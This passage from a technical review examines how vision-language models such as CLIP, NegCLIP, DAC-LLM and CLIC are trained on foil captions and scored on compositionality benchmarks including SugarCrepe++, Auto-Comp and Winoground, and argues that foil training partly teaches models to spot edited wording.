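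Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models had overfitted to artefacts of the rule-made foils. In support of this, even though no swaps appeared in training, training on replace foils raised accuracy by 21 points on rule-made swaps, but by 4 points on SugarCrepe's swaps. Rule-made replacements and swaps both tend to be implausible sentences, which Hsieh and colleagues filtered out of SugarCrepe.

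Fine-tuning on COCO without any foils (second row) raised SugarCrepe scores by 4 to 10 points, probably because SugarCrepe's true captions come from COCO. A paper that compares its foil-trained model only with the original CLIP also attributes this gain to the foils.

### Rewordings that are still true

A foil test shows whether a model lowers its score when an edit makes a caption false. It doesn't show whether the model keeps its score when an edit leaves the caption true. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested both at once by giving each image three captions:

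| | Replace | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | cutting board next to pan | the brown dog and the white cat |
| Foil | cutting board far from pan | the white dog and the brown cat |
| Hard positive | cutting board near pan | the white cat and the brown dog |

The replace set has 27,443 items from VL-CheckList, and the swap set has all 28,748 attribution items from ARO. For the replace set, the researchers wrote fixed substitutes by hand for 14 common relations and 24 common attributes. A model passes an item only if both true captions score higher than the foil. Two of the six possible orders of the three captions pass, so chance is 33.3%.

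Adding a requirement can only lower a score, so a drop from the two-caption test means little by itself. A guesser falls from 50% to 33.3%. More telling is how often the hard positive also outscores the foil when the original caption does. For a guesser this is 67%, and the table gives it for the replace set:

| Model | Replace, original only | Replace, both | Share that survives | Swap, original only | Swap, both |
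|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 76% | 60.5% | 49.6% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 76% | 70.9% | 56.7% |
| SVLC | 76.6% | 44.5% | 58% | 72.4% | 61.6% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 56% | 72.0% | 61.1% |
| People | 97% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

SVLC trains on replace foils, some made by rules and some by a language model that fills in a masked word. DAC-LLM adds longer captions written by a language model. DAC-LLM beats CLIP by 26 points on the ordinary foil test, but by only 2 points when the test includes the hard positives. When DAC-LLM ranks the original above the foil, it ranks the synonym less accurately than random guessing would.

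Kamath and colleagues argue that these models learned to detect edits. Every edited caption the models saw in training was false, so a low score for any caption that looked edited was always right. The average scores on the replace set fit this account. CLIP's were 0.234 for the original, 0.226 for the foil and 0.229 for the hard positive, while DAC-LLM's were 0.160, 0.134 and 0.131.

The damage is less general than the paper suggests. It describes foil-trained models as more brittle than CLIP in almost all cases, where brittle means ranking one true caption above the foil and the other below it. Its table shows this in 10 of 14 comparisons. NegCLIP passes more three-caption items than CLIP on both sets, and every foil-trained model except a variant of SVLC passes more than CLIP on swaps. The replace result is also based on only 38 substitutions, some of them odd. One changes "brown grass"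 to "chestnut grass", which a model may score lower because few people would write it.

### SugarCrepe++

Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024) apply the same three-caption rule to more varied wording in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*. They had a language model, Mistral 7B, reword each true caption in SugarCrepe's replace and swap items. A second instance of the model checked whether the rewording kept the meaning, and two experts corrected the results. People score 97% to 100% on the resulting 4,757 items.

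| Foil type | CLIP, SugarCrepe | NegCLIP, SugarCrepe | CLIP, SugarCrepe++ | NegCLIP, SugarCrepe++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap objects | 59.2% | 75.4% | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| Swap attributes | 65.0% | 76.9% | 45.2% | 58.0% |
| Replace an object | 90.9% | 93.9% | 86.8% | 89.5% |
| Replace an attribute | 80.3% | 87.2% | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Replace a relation | 70.5% | 74.5% | 56.3% | 52.3% |

NegCLIP keeps most of its advantage on swaps, which it trained on, but its 4-point gain on replaced relations becomes a 4-point loss. The swap gains may not all come from foils, since NegCLIP also trained on COCO captions. Dumpala and colleagues found that ViLT and X-VLM, two models that process image and text together, improved on most parts of SugarCrepe++ after ordinary retrieval training on COCO. ViLT gained 21 points on swapped attributes and 24 on replaced relations.

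Models trained on replace foils fare worse. In *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025) report that one such model, DAC-LLM, scores 89.4% on the replace foils in SugarCrepe and 53.7% on those in SugarCrepe++, compared with 80.0% and 69.5% for the original CLIP. On the swap foils in SugarCrepe++, DAC-LLM scores 32.2%, about chance.

### Training on rewordings as well

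If models learn to score edited captions low because every edit in training makes the caption wrong, adding edits that keep the caption correct should help. Kamath and colleagues had a language model reword all 591,753 COCO training captions, then fine-tuned CLIP with one foil and one reworded caption (a hard positive) for each original. Adding the hard positives raised the share of replace items passed from 55.7% to 58.0%, but lowered accuracy on the foils alone from 73.9% to 69.0%. The share of swap items passed rose by only 0.6 points.

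The improvement was also specific to the type of edit used in training. A model trained only on swapped foils and hard positives passed 51.6% of replace items, and one trained only on replacements passed 55.6% of swap items. Training on hard positives without foils produced the opposite error, because the model learned to ignore edits.

CLIC, the method that Peleg and colleagues propose, gets its foils and rewordings cheaply by joining two unrelated photographs into one image. Suppose the captions begin "A brown dog lies on a sofa" and "A child holds a kite". The joined image then has five captions:

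- Two true captions contain both sentences, in either order.
- Two more use other sentences from the photographs' longer descriptions.
- The foil exchanges one word of the same class between the two sentences, as in "A brown kite lies on a sofa. A child holds a dog."

The loss compares each of the four true captions with the foil, and another term pulls the vectors of the first two captions together. Every second training step uses ordinary single images, and training updates only the text encoder. On SugarCrepe++, the version trained on captioned Reddit photographs scored 76.0% on replace foils, up from CLIP's 69.5%, and 61.5% on swap foils, up from 45.7%.

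Peleg and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time. Training with one true caption and one foil improved scores on SugarCrepe but not on SugarCrepe++. Adding more true captions and the loss term that pulls rewordings together raised SugarCrepe++ scores and slightly lowered SugarCrepe scores. This is the best evidence that foils alone teach models to notice changed words, and that models need rewordings to learn which changes alter the meaning.

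However, when the test compares only the captions, this version of CLIC places the two true captions closer to each other than to the foil on 23.1% of swap items, compared with 25.9% for CLIP and 44.8% for NegCLIP. CLIC has therefore improved the match between captions and images without making its text vectors better at grouping captions by meaning.

### The cost to other abilities

Foil training can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that NegCLIP's ImageNet accuracy fell from 75% to 72%. Those scores are too high for CLIP ViT-B/32 without extra training, so they probably come from a classifier trained on the image vectors. In *CLoVe*, Castro, Ziai and colleagues (2024) matched images directly to category names and found a drop from 63.4% to 55.8%. Peleg and colleagues found a drop of only 2.4 points for NegCLIP but 12 points for DAC-LLM.

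Castro and colleagues combine two remedies. They fine-tune on a much larger set of web images whose captions a captioning model wrote, with replace foils, and then average the new weights with the old ones:

*w = (1 − α) · w_old + α · w_new*

They set *α* to 0.6, so a weight that training moved from 0.20 to 0.30 ends up at 0.26. They call this step patching. The SugarCrepe column averages the seven foil types, and the retrieval column averages Recall@5 over four image and video datasets in both directions:

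| Model | SugarCrepe | ImageNet | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 72.9% | 63.4% | 40.4% |
| NegCLIP | 82.5% | 55.8% | 39.7% |
| CLoVe before patching | 85.6% | 53.1% | 34.8% |
| CLoVe after patching | 83.1% | 62.8% | 44.6% |

Patching lowers the SugarCrepe score by 2.5 points and recovers nearly all of the loss on ImageNet. It solves forgetting, but these tests include no hard positives, so they don't show whether the model distinguishes edits that change a caption's meaning from edits that don't. The training captions may also provide a shortcut, because the model that wrote them was trained on COCO and imitates its style. Even without foils, fine-tuning on these captions raised accuracy on ARO's shuffled COCO captions from 47.7% to 70.5%.

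FSC-CLIP, from *Preserving Multi-Modal Capabilities of Pre-trained VLMs for Improving Vision-Linguistic Compositionality* (2024), instead changes the loss to reduce forgetting. It adds a local foil loss to the usual global one and regularises both to limit the harm to CLIP's other abilities. On SCoDA, its accuracy dropped less from single facts to full captions than NegCLIP's did.

### Foil-trained models on Auto-Comp

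*Auto-Comp* tests foil-trained models on generated pictures, where neither COCO's style nor plausibility is much help. TripletCLIP, one of these models, trains on foils from a language model and also has an image generator draw a picture of each foil. The foil is then the right answer for one image, which removes the incentive to mark it down everywhere. These are the scores on plain pictures:

| Test | Chance | Base CLIP | NegCLIP | TripletCLIP |
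|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, two objects, swap | 50% | 55.2% | 59.5% | 64.2% |
| Colours, two objects, confusion | 6.3% | 34.3% | 35.1% | 37.5% |
| Colours, three objects, swap | 16.7% | 15.5% | 18.2% | 23.4% |
| Colours, three objects, confusion | 0.1% | 3.0% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Positions, two objects, swap | 50% | 54.3% | 60.1% | 65.2% |
| Positions, two objects, confusion | 25% | 52.6% | 57.2% | 57.8% |

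*Auto-Comp* concludes that foil training helps on swaps and only marginally on confusion foils. This holds for two coloured objects, where NegCLIP gains 4.3 points on swaps and 0.8 on confusion foils. NegCLIP's training foils only rearrange a caption's own words, so they don't include foils like "a red chair and a blue chair". But the gains carry over better for positions, with 5.8 points on swaps and 4.6 on confusion foils.

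These gains are small compared with people's scores of about 95%. The largest SigLIP 2 model reaches 74.0% on the first test without foil training, so a better base model helped more than foils did. The size of the gains is also uncertain, because part of each difference may come from the starting weights. NegCLIP started from OpenAI's weights, but the baseline's scores are identical to those of *Auto-Comp*'s OpenCLIP ViT-B/32.

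### What a higher score means after foil training

A dislike of edited captions is no help on Winoground's paired photographs. Peleg and colleagues report these group scores, for which chance is 16.7%:

| Model | Winoground group score |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 8.7% |
| NegCLIP | 8.0% |
| DAC-LLM | 4.7% |
| TripletCLIP | 8.2% |
| CLIC, trained on Reddit photographs | 10.7% |

NegCLIP beats CLIP by 22 points on ARO's relation swaps but does no better on Winoground. Winoground is small and its items are mixed, so the flat score doesn't prove that NegCLIP learned nothing. Training on swaps can also improve binding in simple scenes, as it did for coloured shapes with Koishigarina and colleagues' linear map.

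After foil training, a higher benchmark score shows that the model has become better at telling that benchmark's true captions from its foils. On SugarCrepe's swaps, the original CLIP scores 63.3% and NegCLIP 75.3%, but fine-tuning on COCO without foils already gives 70.8%. So 4.5 of the 12 points could be due to the foils, and some of those may come from the model recognising how foils are worded.
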